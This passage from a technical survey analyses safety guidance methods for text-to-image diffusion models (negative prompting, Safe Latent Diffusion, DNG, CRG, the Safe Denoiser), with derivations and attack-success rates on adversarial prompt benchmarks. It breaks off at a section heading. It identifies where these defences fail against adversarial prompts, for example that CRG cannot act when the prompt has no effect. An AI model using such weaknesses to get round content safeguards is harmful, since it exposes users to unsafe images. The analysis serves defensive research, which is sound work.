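Even when the implied density can be normalised, the sampler may not produce it, and this is true even of ordinary guidance towards a prompt. The nominal target of classifier-free guidance is proportional to p(x) p(c | x)^w. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) give an example that can be solved exactly. The distribution of all images is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, and the distribution of images that fit the prompt is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The nominal target then has variance 2/(w + 1), which is 0.5 at w = 3. The stochastic sampler instead produces a variance of 0.39 and the deterministic one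 0.25, although the two agree without guidance.

Their formulas also hold for negative weights, where they describe negative prompting. At w = −1 the target's variance is 2/0, the simplest case of the normalisation failure. The samplers nevertheless return ordinary Gaussians, with variance 4.67 for the stochastic sampler and 4 for the deterministic one, about twice the spread of the original images. A sampler can therefore still run when the target density cannot be normalised, but its output cannot be predicted from that density.

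Bradley and Nakkiran also prove that, in the limit of small steps, the stochastic sampler with guidance weight w alternates two moves. The first is an unguided deterministic step conditioned on the prompt. The second is one step of Langevin dynamics, a noisy uphill move on the density p_t(x) p_t(c | x)^(2w − 1). Repeating this second move many times at a fixed noise level would eventually sample from that density, which is more sharply tilted than the nominal target whenever w exceeds 1. Since the sampler takes only one such step before the noise level changes, it does not sample from that density either.

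The direction of the error matters for safety, and *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) derives it for two classes that occupy separate intervals. The nominal target is then the same at every weight of 1 or more, but as the weight grows, the samples crowd towards the edge of the chosen interval farthest from the other class. If the two classes are "safe" and "unsafe", strong guidance skews the samples towards the safe images least like the unsafe ones, although all the safe images are equally safe.

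They prove a stronger negative result for imperfect scores. However small the average score error, there are cases in which a large enough guidance weight produces samples outside the support of the data distribution. The guided path first leaves the support and then returns. The network has seen almost no training examples there, so an error in its score can prevent the return.

Some of these distortions may weaken in high dimensions. The survey by Mirafzali and Marinescu reports an analysis of Gaussian mixtures in which the distortions vanish as the dimension grows, provided that the number of classes grows more slowly than exponentially. With exponentially many classes, or a continuum of them, the distortions persist. Text prompts seem closer to the second case, since descriptions can vary gradually, but nobody has proved such a result for Stable Diffusion. The survey also describes Feynman–Kac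 correctors, which run many copies of the sampler, weight each by the terms that guidance leaves out, and resample. This approximates the nominal target, which would still be the wrong target for negative prompting.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, tried to make the subtraction selective. Their method, first released in 2022 and usually abbreviated SLD, keeps the user's own negative prompt free for other purposes. It adds a fixed safety concept S, a list of twenty words and phrases that runs from "hate" and "harassment" to "brutality" and "cruelty". At each step the network predicts the noise three times: with the empty prompt (ε_∅), with the user's prompt (ε_c) and with the safety concept (ε_S). The sampler then uses

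ε_guided = ε_∅ + w [ε_c − ε_∅ − m (ε_S − ε_∅)].

The weight m has a separate value for each element of the compressed image:

m = min(1, k |ε_c − ε_S|) where ε_c − ε_S < θ, and m = 0 elsewhere.

Here k is a scale and θ is a threshold. The published equation has a maximum instead of the minimum, but the accompanying text describes a cap, and Koulischer and colleagues use a minimum.

Safe Latent Diffusion also leaves out safety guidance during the first steps, called the warm-up period, to preserve the image's overall composition. Momentum adds a running average of past safety terms to the current one, to remove large unsafe content faster. The average starts building during the warm-up, before the sampler applies it.

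Schramowski and colleagues offer four presets for Safe Latent Diffusion, from weak to maximum, because different users, such as artists and young children, need different settings. They tested the presets on I2P, a set of prompts introduced in the same paper, generating ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion v1.4. An image counted as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Scale k | Threshold θ | Momentum scale | Inappropriate images |
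|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | – | – | 39% |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | – | 18% |
| SLD weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| SLD medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% |
| SLD strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% |
| SLD maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 9% |

The negative prompt here is the safety concept, used in place of the empty prompt. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that negative prompting reduces harmful output less than SLD does, but this is true only for SLD's two stronger presets. They also estimate that Q16's false alarms alone would produce a rate of about 9%, the figure in the last row, so the maximum preset may produce very few truly harmful images on these prompts.

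These results were strong when they appeared, but ordinary users wrote the I2P prompts without trying to defeat a defence. Kim and colleagues found that 88.1% of SLD's images were unsafe on the adversarial MMA-Diffusion prompts, compared with 96.2% without protection.

Below its cap, the weight m grows as a run becomes safer, because it grows with the size of the difference ε_c − ε_S. This difference is small when a run is heading for harm, since the user's prompt and the safety concept then lead to similar predictions, and it is larger in a harmless run. Kim and colleagues object to this and contrast it with the posterior odds of harm, which rise with the danger.

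The objection is right about the formula, but the cap changes the result in practice. In the strong preset, m reaches its limit of 1 once the difference exceeds 0.0005. Noise is typically about 1 in size per element, so m is nearly always either 1 or 0, depending on the threshold. This would work tolerably if the threshold tested whether the two predictions were close, but the comparison keeps its sign, so an element where ε_c is far below ε_S passes as easily as one where the two agree.

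We can see the consequence in the two-outcome pixel if we take the prompted and unprompted predictions to be the same and set w to 1. At a² = 0.5, the difference ε_c − ε_S is −0.38, −1.60 and −1.97 at x = −1, 0 and +1. All three values are below every preset's threshold, so m equals 1 throughout and SLD, momentum aside, reproduces negative prompting with a constant weight. If we exchange the labels, so that +1 is the unsafe value with probability 0.2 and −1 is the safe one, the problem is mirrored and the differences become 0.38, 1.60 and 1.97 at x = +1, 0 and −1. The strong preset is then off at all three points and switches on only when the chance of harm approaches 99%. The maximum preset, with its threshold of 1, is on only at x = +1, the riskiest of the three points, which is roughly the behaviour we want.

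The danger was the same in both versions of the problem, and only the sign of the numbers differed. Both situations can occur among the thousands of elements in a single compressed image, so SLD's weight varies with the risk in only some of them.

This also explains why the maximum preset often behaves like a negative prompt, as the original paper observed. Its threshold of 1 lets almost every element pass. Koulischer and colleagues found the same when they used SLD to remove one class of picture from small image collections. SLD left the class in place when the threshold was too low and turned into negative prompting when it was too high. They did find separate weights per element useful at modest levels of safety, where SLD disturbed the images least. They thought this was probably because it can remove a detail locally and leave the rest of the image alone.

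### Several kinds of harm at once

SLD's safety concept combines seven categories of harm in one text. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, tested whether this combined concept protects against each category as well as a concept covering only that category. They ran SLD on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with different keyword lists, using 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts, and counted the harmful images.

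| Keywords in the safety concept | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (no guidance) | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Using only the keywords for sexual content almost eliminates harmful images from the sexual prompts, but using the full list, which includes those keywords, leaves nearly half of the images harmful.

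Xiang and colleagues explain this by comparing the categories' safety directions. They computed each category's direction separately and found that some overlap, some are opposed, and these relations change from step to step. They then measured the component of the full list's direction along each category's own direction. On sexual prompts, the component for sexual content was notably small, which suggests that the other categories had partly cancelled it.

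The supplement to *When Safety Collides* repeats the comparison with other keyword lists and models. The dilution appears each time, though its size varies. With 42 detailed keywords, the share of sexual prompts that produce harmful images rises from 2.8% for the matching category to 25.8% for the full list. In Stable Diffusion 3 it rises from 7.8% to 18.2%, and with the prompt filter SAFREE it rises from 32.6% to 63.0%. There is weaker evidence that hate keywords make the results for sexual prompts worse than no guidance. The increase from 67.2% to 72.4% on 500 prompts is close to what chance could produce, and it disappears with the detailed keywords and in Stable Diffusion 3.

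Exact conditioning has no such trouble with a longer list. Split the unsafe images into categories that do not overlap, with "violent and sexual" as a category of its own. Let P_k be the chance that the noisy image ends in category k, and D_k the average of that category's images compatible with x. Since D_unsafe is the average of the D_k weighted by the P_k, the correction becomes

D_safe = D + Σ_k (P_k / h) (D − D_k).

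Each category has its own weight. On a sexual prompt with no hint of hate, the hate term vanishes and does not weaken the others. The denominator is the chance of avoiding every category at once, so we can't add up corrections computed separately for each category. If two categories have a 40% chance each and the chance of avoiding both is 20%, the right weight is 2 for each, whereas computing each weight separately gives 0.67.

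Guidance can therefore be correct even when its pushes away from two harms oppose each other. Suppose a pixel has a safe value of 0, with probability 0.8, and unsafe values of −1 and +1, with probability 0.1 each. At x = 0 the two pushes cancel, which is correct because the denoiser D is already 0. At a² = 0.5 and x = −1, the probabilities of ending at −1 and +1 are 0.23 and 0.01, and D is −0.22. The exact pushes are +0.24 and −0.02, which bring D back to 0. With a constant weight of 1 for each harm, the pushes are +0.78 and −1.22, which move D to −0.66, closer to the more likely harm at −1.

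In principle, one text could cover both harms. If the model treated the list as "any of these", its prediction at x = −1 would be about −0.89, close to the nearer harm, and the push would be in the right direction. But the losses that Xiang and colleagues measured suggest that the text encoder represents twenty keywords more like a description of one picture containing all of them.

Their remedy makes a separate prediction for every category at each step, then applies SLD with only the category whose direction best matches the prompt's. This is a crude version of the exact weights, with all the weight on one category, and it still doesn't estimate how likely harm is. On the larger T2VSafetyBench set, from which the 1,000 prompts came, it reduced SLD's harmful share from 25.2% to 9.8%. The wording of the list mattered almost as much, since only replacing SLD's keywords with synonyms reduced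 the share to 14.8%.

### Against the conditions for exactness

Exact conditioning requires a definition of harm in terms of finished images. Negative prompting and SLD instead define harm with words, so they avoid whatever the model associates with those words, and replacing a word with a synonym changes what they avoid.

The weight on the safety correction should equal the posterior odds of harm. Negative prompting uses a constant weight, so most of its correction goes to runs that were already safe. SLD's weight acts almost like an on-off switch, and its relation to risk depends on the sign of an internal number. The correction should not be scaled any further, but SLD multiplies its safety term by the prompt weight w, and in the common form of negative prompting, w alone sets the strength. SLD also uses momentum, which brings in earlier steps, while the exact correction depends only on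 the current noisy image and its noise level.

Both methods also draw their starting noise as usual, which matters little. No method in this denoiser form can meet the last condition, an accurate score, once the prompt weight exceeds 1.

In this respect, both methods push the sampler without conditioning it. At the stronger settings, they still removed half or more of the flagged images on I2P, using at most one extra prediction per step. The wrong weight is also the easiest of these faults to fix. Both methods already compute a prediction for the unwanted concept, which can serve as a rough D_unsafe. They still need an estimate, at each step, of how likely the run is to end in harm.

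## Guidance weighted by the estimated chance of harm

Two later methods compute the missing estimate during generation from the network's own predictions, without a separate classifier. Dynamic Negative Guidance (DNG; Koulischer and colleagues) tracks a probability of harm and uses the corresponding odds as the guidance weight. Concept Removal Guidance (CRG) computes a score for the unwanted concept and intervenes only when the score passes a threshold.

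### Reading the chance of harm from the sampler's steps

The h-transform multiplies the probability of moving from the current image x to each possible next image y by h(y)/h(x). Likewise, if q = 1 − h is the chance of harm, the step from x to y is q(y)/q(x) times as common among runs that end in harm as among all runs. DNG uses this relation in reverse. It divides the step's probability under a model of the unwanted images by its probability under the ordinary model to find the factor by which q changes.

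Each step is approximately a Gaussian bell with variance σ². Let μ be its centre under the ordinary model and μ₋ its centre under the unwanted one. Then

log q(y) = log q(x) + [|y − μ|² − |y − μ₋|²] / 2σ².

The sampler starts with a prior, a guess at the overall share of harmful images, and updates this estimated chance of harm, q, after every step. The estimate rises when the new image lands closer to the unwanted prediction than to the ordinary one, and falls otherwise. The guidance weight is λ₀ q/(1 − q), with an adjustable scale λ₀. Koulischer and colleagues prove that with a stochastic sampler the exact value of q depends only on the current image, not on the path that led there, because both models undo the same noising process. This matters because guidance changes the path along which the sampler tracks q.

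The two-outcome pixel starts at x = 0 with a² = 0.5, where the chance of harm is 0.20, and takes one step to a² = 0.6. The ordinary model predicts 0.15 for the next pixel, the unsafe model predicts −0.26, and the variance of the step is 0.13. If the pixel lands at −0.2, the estimated chance of harm rises to 0.32, while the true value is 0.35. If it lands at 0.3, the estimate falls to 0.067, while the true value is 0.073. The estimates are off because the next pixel follows a mixture of two overlapping bell curves, one for each outcome, and the formula replaces them with a single curve. The errors vanish as the steps shrink.

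The same approximation can fail outright when harm is nearly certain. Suppose the pixel moves from x = −1, where the chance of harm is 0.81, to −1.35, about one standard deviation beyond the unsafe prediction. The estimated chance of harm is then 1.10, which makes the odds negative, so the guidance would push the pixel towards harm.

Koulischer and colleagues tested the estimate on a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. They drew 100,000 samples without guidance and sorted them by whether they ended in the forbidden part of the mixture. In both groups, the average estimate stayed close to the exact average throughout the run. This is encouraging, but group averages can hide errors in individual runs, and the weight depends on the estimate in each run.

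### The prior and the repairs

Somebody has to choose the prior. A later theory explains what a wrong choice does. Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, study the target

(1 + α) p₊ − α p₋,

where p₊ is a distribution to promote, p₋ is one to suppress and α is a positive constant. Let p₊ be the original model, p₋ its unsafe images, and α the overall odds of harm. The target is then exact conditioning, and the weight they derive equals the posterior odds.

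Some harm remains if the prior is too small. In the pixel example, where the true share of harm is 20%, a prior of 10% would leave 11% of runs harmful even with perfect tracking. If the prior is too large, the target becomes negative around the unsafe images. Liao and colleagues prove, under regularity assumptions, that their exact deterministic sampler never reaches this negative region or a buffer zone next to it, so an overstated prior also removes some safe images. The proof does not cover samplers that approximate these dynamics with finite steps, estimated ratios or capped weights.

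The same paper gives a tracking rule for deterministic samplers, which need an extra term for how the flow expands or contracts. In a nudity test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the method lowered attack success on Ring-A-Bell from 15.19% to 6.33%. It used small trained add-ons to the network for safe and unsafe images, so the result is only weak evidence about guidance without training.

In practice, the prior in DNG is a tuning constant. Koulischer and colleagues set it to 0.25 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, although the class they removed makes up about a tenth of each dataset.

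The update itself also needs repair. A model trained only on cats predicts a half-finished truck very badly, while the ordinary model predicts a half-finished cat quite well. Evidence against the unwanted class therefore arrives in much larger amounts than evidence for it. The working version of the rule is

log q(y) = log q(x) + {τ [|y − μ|² − |y − μ₋|²] + δ} / 2σ²,

followed by a clamp that keeps q between a minimum and a maximum.

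The temperature τ, usually about 0.2, damps the random fluctuations, but also real evidence by just as much. Evidence that should raise the estimate from 0.01 to 0.50 raises it only to 0.022. The offset δ raises the estimate at every step, whatever the image shows. Because δ is divided by σ², it has the most effect late in generation, when the fresh noise is small. The clamp prevents impossible values like the 1.10 above, but it also limits the correction in the runs most certain to end in harm.

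None of these repairs preserves the meaning of q as a probability. Over unmodified runs, an exact estimate has the same average at every noise level. A temperature below 1 makes the average drift downwards and the offset makes it drift upwards, but the two need not cancel. Exactness also requires that no further factor multiply the odds, and the scale λ₀, around 5 in the class-removal experiments, is such a factor. DNG therefore starts from the right formula but applies a tuned rule of the same general form.

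### Removing a class, and ignoring an irrelevant prompt

In the main experiments, Koulischer and colleagues removed one class at a time from unconditional models of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a second model trained only on that class. They tested the first four classes of each dataset and sorted the generated images with a classifier. They measured safety by the share of images in the forbidden class, and damage to the other nine classes by the KL divergence from an ideal distribution, in which those nine have equal shares and the forbidden class has none.

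This test comes closer to measuring exact conditioning than the usual safety benchmarks do, because it penalises a method for changing the balance between permitted classes. When very few forbidden images remained, DNG had a lower divergence than negative prompting and SLD for every class tested.

In one run that removed zeros from MNIST, the sampler still produced too many ones and sevens, the digits least like a zero, and too few twos and fives. A guidance scale above 1 would have this effect, since it penalises an image when its resemblance to the forbidden class makes it uncertain whether the image will end up there.

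In the test on Stable Diffusion 2, the prediction for the user's prompt replaced that of the ordinary model, and the prediction for the negative prompt replaced that of the unwanted one. The test compared related and unrelated negative prompts, which altered the picture almost equally under ordinary negative prompting. With DNG, the estimated chance of the unwanted content was orders of magnitude smaller for the unrelated prompt, so the weight fell to practically zero. The gap between the two CLIP similarities averaged 0.052 with DNG and 0.007 with negative prompting, and it was larger with DNG on all five prompts. With "egg, sausage" as the negative prompt for an English breakfast, DNG removed the egg and left the bread.

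Koulischer and colleagues present these results as a demonstration of the method's promise. They tested five prompts with 32 images each, and chose the related negative prompts after seeing what the model drew. Each prompt had its own temperature and offset. They did not use an object detector to check that the unwanted object was gone, so a large change in the picture counted as success. They also warn that the user loses some control. A higher starting weight can make the estimate drop at first and then follow the same course as before, leaving the image no further from its unguided version.

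### From classes to text

Chang and colleagues object that DNG reliably avoids a concept only if the model gives the negative prompt a probability near 1 for every image that shows the concept. This is hard to arrange with a text-to-image model because many prompts can describe the same image, whereas a digit belongs to only one class. The model learned from captions, so the probability it gives "nudity" reflects how likely that text is to accompany an image, and a nude figure on a beach could have many other captions. The posterior that DNG tracks can therefore stay moderate even when an image clearly shows nudity.

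ContrastiveCFG sets the guidance weight without using the posterior. The weight shrinks as the negative and unconditional noise predictions move apart. In the two-outcome pixel at a² = 0.5, with the rule's temperature set to 1, the weights at x = −1, 0 and +1 are 0.93, 0.14 and 0.04, while the exact odds are 4.23, 0.25 and 0.015. Unlike a constant weight, these weights fall in the same order as the odds. But they never exceed 1, and they are close to 1 early in every run because the noise predictions barely differ then.

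The tracking also suffers because the negative prompt predicts nudity in general, not nudity in the user's scene. If w is the guidance weight, the average change in log q at each step, before the repairs, is

−(1 + 2w) |μ₋ − μ|² / 2σ².

With exact models and no guidance, occasional sharp rises in q offset this steady fall in its logarithm. With a mismatched prediction, μ₋ is far from μ only because it belongs to a different scene, so the estimate falls even in a run that is heading for harm.

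*Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Handke and colleagues, 2025) describes a related fault, called self-reference bias, in a method that tracks a posterior for ordinary prompts. The sampler follows one model's predictions, so its path naturally fits that model well. The remedy is again an offset.

*Concept Removal Guidance* objects more generally that a posterior compares a concept with its complement, and that for open-ended text "everything but nudity" is not a coherent alternative class. This is a fair criticism of the estimate, but less so of the target. If harm is a property of finished images, the complement is the set of acceptable images, and exact conditioning is well defined. But a text-to-image model provides no prior for the concept given the user's prompt and no joint prediction for the concept and the prompt, so both have to be guessed. The paper also raises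 the objection already noted, that the odds are unstable near certainty.

### Scoring the presence of a concept

CRG replaces the probability with a score. Write ε_c, ε_∅ and ε₋ for the noise predictions with the user's prompt, the empty prompt and the negative prompt. The derivation starts from the average, over images the prompt would produce, of the log-probability that an image matches the negative prompt. Apart from a constant, this is a difference between two KL divergences: how far the prompt's images are from images in general, minus how far they are from images of the unwanted concept. Each divergence splits into a sum over denoising steps, and each step contributes a multiple of

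|ε_c − ε_∅|² − |ε_c − ε₋|².

The contribution is positive when the prompted prediction is closer to the prediction for the unwanted concept than to the prediction for the empty prompt. It is the same kind of evidence that DNG accumulates, averaged over the fresh noise in the step and measured relative to the empty prompt.

CRG computes the concept-presence score C of an unfinished image by adding two terms. The first is the evidence from the steps already taken, computed with the noise predictions the sampler used. The second approximates the possible finished images by Gaussians around the denoiser's guesses, which gives the same difference for the current step, multiplied by K/2, where the constant K sets how much this term counts.

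The sampler then solves a small optimisation problem at every step: find the noise prediction closest to ε_c whose score is at most a limit C_max. Let Δ = ε₋ − ε_∅ be the direction of the unwanted concept. The score is linear in the prediction, so the permitted predictions form a half-space and the nearest one lies straight along Δ. If C is already within the limit, nothing changes. Otherwise

ε_new = ε_c − w Δ, with w = (C − C_max) / (K |Δ|²).

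Moving by −wΔ lowers the score by K w |Δ|², which equals the excess. The weight grows in proportion to the excess and doesn't explode, as odds do, when the estimated chance of harm approaches 1.

This rule makes the least change to one step's prediction, whereas the h-transform makes the least change to the distribution of whole runs. CRG has no target distribution, and its limit, C_max, can't be interpreted as a probability. The published settings for C_max are 30 on Stable Diffusion v1.4, 75 on SDXL (a larger model in the same family) and 0 on Stable Diffusion 3.

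The formula can also miss harmful images that the model produces by default. If the user's prompt has no effect, ε_c equals ε_∅ and the score cannot be positive, however often the model produces nudity. CRG would then never intervene under any of the published limits. It is designed to catch prompts that steer the model towards harm, as adversarial prompts do.

In the experiments, the sampler goes further than the least-change solution. On Stable Diffusion v1.4 it multiplies w by 1.8, which takes the score well below the limit. Attack success on MMA-Diffusion fell from 41.7% with a multiplier of 1.4 to 16.4% at 1.8 and 8.3% at 2.2. Reducing the look-ahead K from 16 to 2, with the limit reduced in proportion, raised attack success on the same set from 16.4% to 39.0%.

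### Safety results

*Concept Removal Guidance* compares the methods on nudity prompts, with NudeNet at a threshold of 0.6. The numbers after Ring-A-Bell distinguish versions of the set with different prompt lengths.

| Model and prompt set | Unprotected | Negative prompt | DNG | CRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4, Ring-A-Bell 16 | 92.6% | 21.1% | 22.1% | 1.1% |
| SD v1.4, Ring-A-Bell 38 | 92.6% | 21.1% | 20.0% | 2.1% |
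| SD v1.4, Ring-A-Bell 77 | 89.5% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 2.1% |
| SD v1.4, P4D | 85.4% | 33.8% | 22.5% | 2.6% |
| SD v1.4, UnlearnDiff | 65.5% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 5.9% |
| SD v1.4, MMA-Diffusion | 94.9% | 45.3% | 13.9% | 16.4% |
| SDXL, P4D | 74.8% | 20.5% | 14.6% | 6.0% |
| SDXL, UnlearnDiff | 49.3% | 14.1% | 9.9% | 7.7% |
| SDXL, MMA-Diffusion | 44.0% | 6.4% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| SD v3, P4D | 67.5% | 13.9% | 13.2% | 6.0% |
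| SD v3, UnlearnDiff | 54.2% | 20.4% | 18.3% | 8.5% |
| SD v3, MMA-Diffusion | 48.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

CRG has the lowest rate in ten of the twelve rows and ties for the lowest in another. DNG performs about as well as negative prompting on Ring-A-Bell, so its better-founded weight didn't help on those prompts. It is clearly better on MMA-Diffusion.

The table tests a modified version of DNG. Replacing the joint prediction with the negative prompt's own prediction gave little benefit, so the CRG experiments approximate the joint score by adding the scores for the two prompts and subtracting the unconditional score. They also use a temperature of 1.5, which exaggerates the evidence, whereas Koulischer and colleagues used about 0.2, which damps it. At a temperature of 0.5, DNG let through 51.7% of P4D attacks, and raising λ₀ from 1 to 10 increased this to 64.2%. The formula for the average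 change in log q suggests that this happens because stronger guidance lowers the estimated chance of harm faster, which then switches the guidance off.

At a temperature of 2, DNG's rates fell to 12.6% on P4D, 7.0% on UnlearnDiff and 7.9% on MMA-Diffusion, the last well below CRG's default. Setting CRG's limit to 0 lowered its rates to 2.1%, 1.3% and 7.9%. With both methods, lowering the rates this way somewhat degrades harmless images. The choice of settings therefore explains the ranking on MMA-Diffusion but not CRG's lead on the other two sets.

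DNG's success on MMA-Diffusion depends on very large weights. Capping the weight at 50, which corresponds to a 98% chance of harm, raised the attack success rate from 13.9% to 39.1%. Much of DNG's protection therefore came from estimates above 98%, where the odds are most sensitive to error.

The choice of negative prompt may give CRG an advantage. According to *Concept Removal Guidance*, its developers used the concept-presence score to select seven terms on images from P4D and MMA-Diffusion, two of the sets in the table. In a fairer comparison, which used eight keywords from the chatbot Grok, CRG kept most of its lead. It let through 5.3% of attacks on P4D and 4.9% on UnlearnDiff, against 24.5% and 21.8% for DNG. DNG stayed ahead on MMA-Diffusion, where it let through 22.9% against 27.1% for CRG.

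On this evidence, CRG is the better choice for an operator who mainly wants to stop adversarial nudity prompts. Both methods need one extra prediction per step and take about 50% longer than the unprotected model. CRG also works with a deterministic sampler, where it let through 9.9% of MMA-Diffusion attacks, compared with 59.8% for negative prompting. It is unknown whether CRG preserves the balance between safe images, because nobody has tried it on the class-removal test, in which DNG did well. Nothing in CRG's construction gives a reason to expect that it would.

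CRG's lead is narrower for violence. On three sets of violent Ring-A-Bell prompts, attacks succeeded 25% to 30% of the time against CRG, 35% to 40% against DNG and 63% to 76% against negative prompting, as judged by the Q16 classifier. CRG can also handle violence and nudity together by correcting for one and then the other. This lowered the violence rates slightly, to 22% to 26%, but raised attack success on MMA-Diffusion's nudity prompts from 16.4% to 20.5%. Each correction has its own weight, so the two harms do not dilute each other, unlike in SLD's combined list. But when the two directions conflict, the second correction can push the first score back over its limit. A single projection onto both constraints would prevent this.

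## The Safe Denoiser and repulsion from stored examples

Negative prompting, SLD and CRG rely on text descriptions of the unwanted content, but some content is hard to describe. Kim and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion v1.4 the prompt "If Barbie were the face of the world's most famous paintings". The model reproduced the style of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which the prompt never mentions, so a text filter would have had nothing to remove. They then gave the sampler a negation set, a stored collection of example images to avoid, containing four versions of the painting. The output still showed Barbie, but no longer in Munch's style. This is a single prompt judged by eye, but it shows the appeal of using example images.

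### Estimating the unsafe average from stored images

The Safe Denoiser, the method of Kim and colleagues, estimates D_unsafe(x), the unsafe average in the exact correction, from N stored images y_1, …, y_N:

D_unsafe(x) ≈ Σ w_n y_n, with w_n proportional to exp(−|x − a y_n|² / 2s²) and the weights summing to one.

This would be exact if the stored images were the only unsafe ones and all were equally common. It needs no extra network calls. With 515 stored images, the time per generated image rose from 3.18 to 3.20 seconds.

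Early in generation the weights are nearly equal, and the estimate is a blurry average of the whole collection. Later the weights concentrate on the nearest image. A stored image whose squared distance exceeds the nearest one's by 10s² gets less than 1% of the nearest one's weight, and differences of that size are common when an image has thousands of elements. The estimate is then almost a copy of one stored image, whereas the true D_unsafe also averages over the many compatible unsafe images that are not in the collection. Kim and colleagues found that late in generation this term acts as structured noise and damages the image, so in text-to-image generation they use it only at early steps.

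### Replacing the safe density with a constant

The exact weight is the posterior odds of harm, which can be written as

odds = [P(unsafe) / P(safe)] × p_unsafe,t(x) / p_safe,t(x),

where the two densities belong to noised unsafe images and noised safe images. The negation set gives an estimate of the upper density, the average of N Gaussian bells. The lower one would require a similar sum over all the safe training images, of which there are billions, at every step. Kim and colleagues therefore replace everything except the unsafe density with a constant η:

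weight = η p_unsafe,t(x).

They argue that the unsafe density alone captures the trend, since it rises as x becomes more likely to be unsafe. The two-outcome pixel isolates the cost of this step. Its only unsafe value is −1, so a negation set containing −1 gives the exact D_unsafe and the exact unsafe density. The constant is the only remaining source of error. At a² = 0.5:

| Noisy pixel x | Unsafe density | Odds of harm | η needed | Denoiser with η = 0.73 | Denoiser with η = 8.2 |
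|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.52 | 4.23 | 8.2 | −0.47 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 5.09 |
| +1 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.48 | 1.01 | 1.47 |

The correct denoiser is 1 in every row, and no constant η produces it. The η needed is 0.25 / p_safe,t(x), so it is largest where safe images are scarce, which is where harm is likely. A constant that suits x = 0 is eleven times too small at x = −1. Beyond the stored example, the weight falls as harm becomes almost certain. At x = −2 the odds of harm are 72, but the unsafe density has dropped to 0.11, which weakens the push. The weight does rank the three points in the table correctly, which a constant weight cannot do.

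The published text-to-image settings depart further from the formula. They use the kernel exp(−|u − y_n|² / 2σ²), with σ fixed at 1.0 when the method is combined with SLD and at 3.15 when it is combined with the prompt filter SAFREE. *Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) reports that the implementation takes u to be the denoiser's guess at the finished image. This kernel never exceeds 1, so the weight never exceeds η, which is 0.03 with SLD and 0.33 with SAFREE. As odds, these limits mean a 3% and a 25% chance of harm. On MMA-Diffusion, where 96.2% of images generated without protection are unsafe, the overall odds are about 25 to 1. The weight is therefore a tuned strength, not an estimate of the odds. A threshold, also tuned, switches the correction off when the kernel average is low.

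The user's prompt causes a separate problem. The combined sampler uses

D_guided = D_safe(x) + w [D(x | c) − D(x)],

which corrects the unprompted denoiser and then adds the prompt's pull, with SLD or SAFREE modifying that pull. Suppose a prompt raises the pixel's chance of harm from 20% to 80%. At x = 0, D is 0.60 and D(x | c) is −0.60. Even with a perfect D_safe of 1, the formula gives −0.20 at w = 1, while exact conditioning of the prompted model gives 1. At w = 7.5 it gives −8.0, compared with −8.4 for no safety correction at all. An adversarial prompt acts through the very term that the Safe Denoiser leaves alone.

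### Results on harmful prompts

For the nudity tests, Kim and colleagues built the negation set from images that Stable Diffusion v1.4 had itself generated from I2P prompts. They kept the 515 to which NudeNet gave a nudity probability above 0.6. These are the attack success rates:

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% |
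| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% |

The Safe Denoiser gives the largest gain when combined with SLD on MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts avoid explicit words. On its own, it let through 63.3% of the MMA-Diffusion attacks, slightly more than SAFREE alone. The best combination still let through nearly half of them.

Kim and colleagues report no error bars. The MMA-Diffusion gains, on 1,000 prompts, are far too large to be due to chance, but Ring-A-Bell has only 79 prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3, the Safe Denoiser lowered the Ring-A-Bell rate from 30.4% to 20.3%, or from 24 images to 16, which chance could explain. They also used NudeNet at the same threshold to choose the stored images and to score the results, so any kind of nudity that NudeNet misses is absent from both the negation set and the count of failures.

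For broader harms, the Safe Denoiser used 3,000 stored images generated from I2P prompts and was tested on CoPro. Adding it lowered the average probability of an inappropriate image from 0.223 to 0.187 for the unprotected model, from 0.170 to 0.151 with SLD, and from 0.153 to 0.144 with SAFREE. The largest drop was for self-harm, from 0.319 to 0.209 on the unprotected model. With SAFREE, however, the probability rose from 0.144 to 0.161 for illegal activity and from 0.150 to 0.159 for shocking content.

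### What the theorem still covers

Kim and colleagues' theorem, the safe-denoiser identity, is correct, but it describes a sampler that has the exact D_unsafe and the exact odds at every step. The implemented sampler has neither. Kim and colleagues nonetheless write that the theorem ensures "theoretical safety" and that the method offers "safety guarantees", and they say a rival method does not guarantee samples from a safe distribution.

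In the paper's two-dimensional example, samples still landed in the unsafe region at half the exact weight, and at double the weight the sampler also avoided nearby safe points. Stopping the guidance after the early steps also removes the guarantee, even if everything else is exact. In the two-outcome pixel example, exact guidance up to a² = 0.5 and none afterwards would still leave about 10% of runs harmful, half the original share.

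Two of the Safe Denoiser's researchers, Amman Yusuf and Mijung Park, later worked on a version for text that approximates the weight in the same way. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) states that because of this approximation, the text implementation offers "no theoretical safety guarantees". The same reasoning applies to the image version, so the evidence for the Safe Denoiser has to come from its measured results.

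### A fixed distance from each stored image

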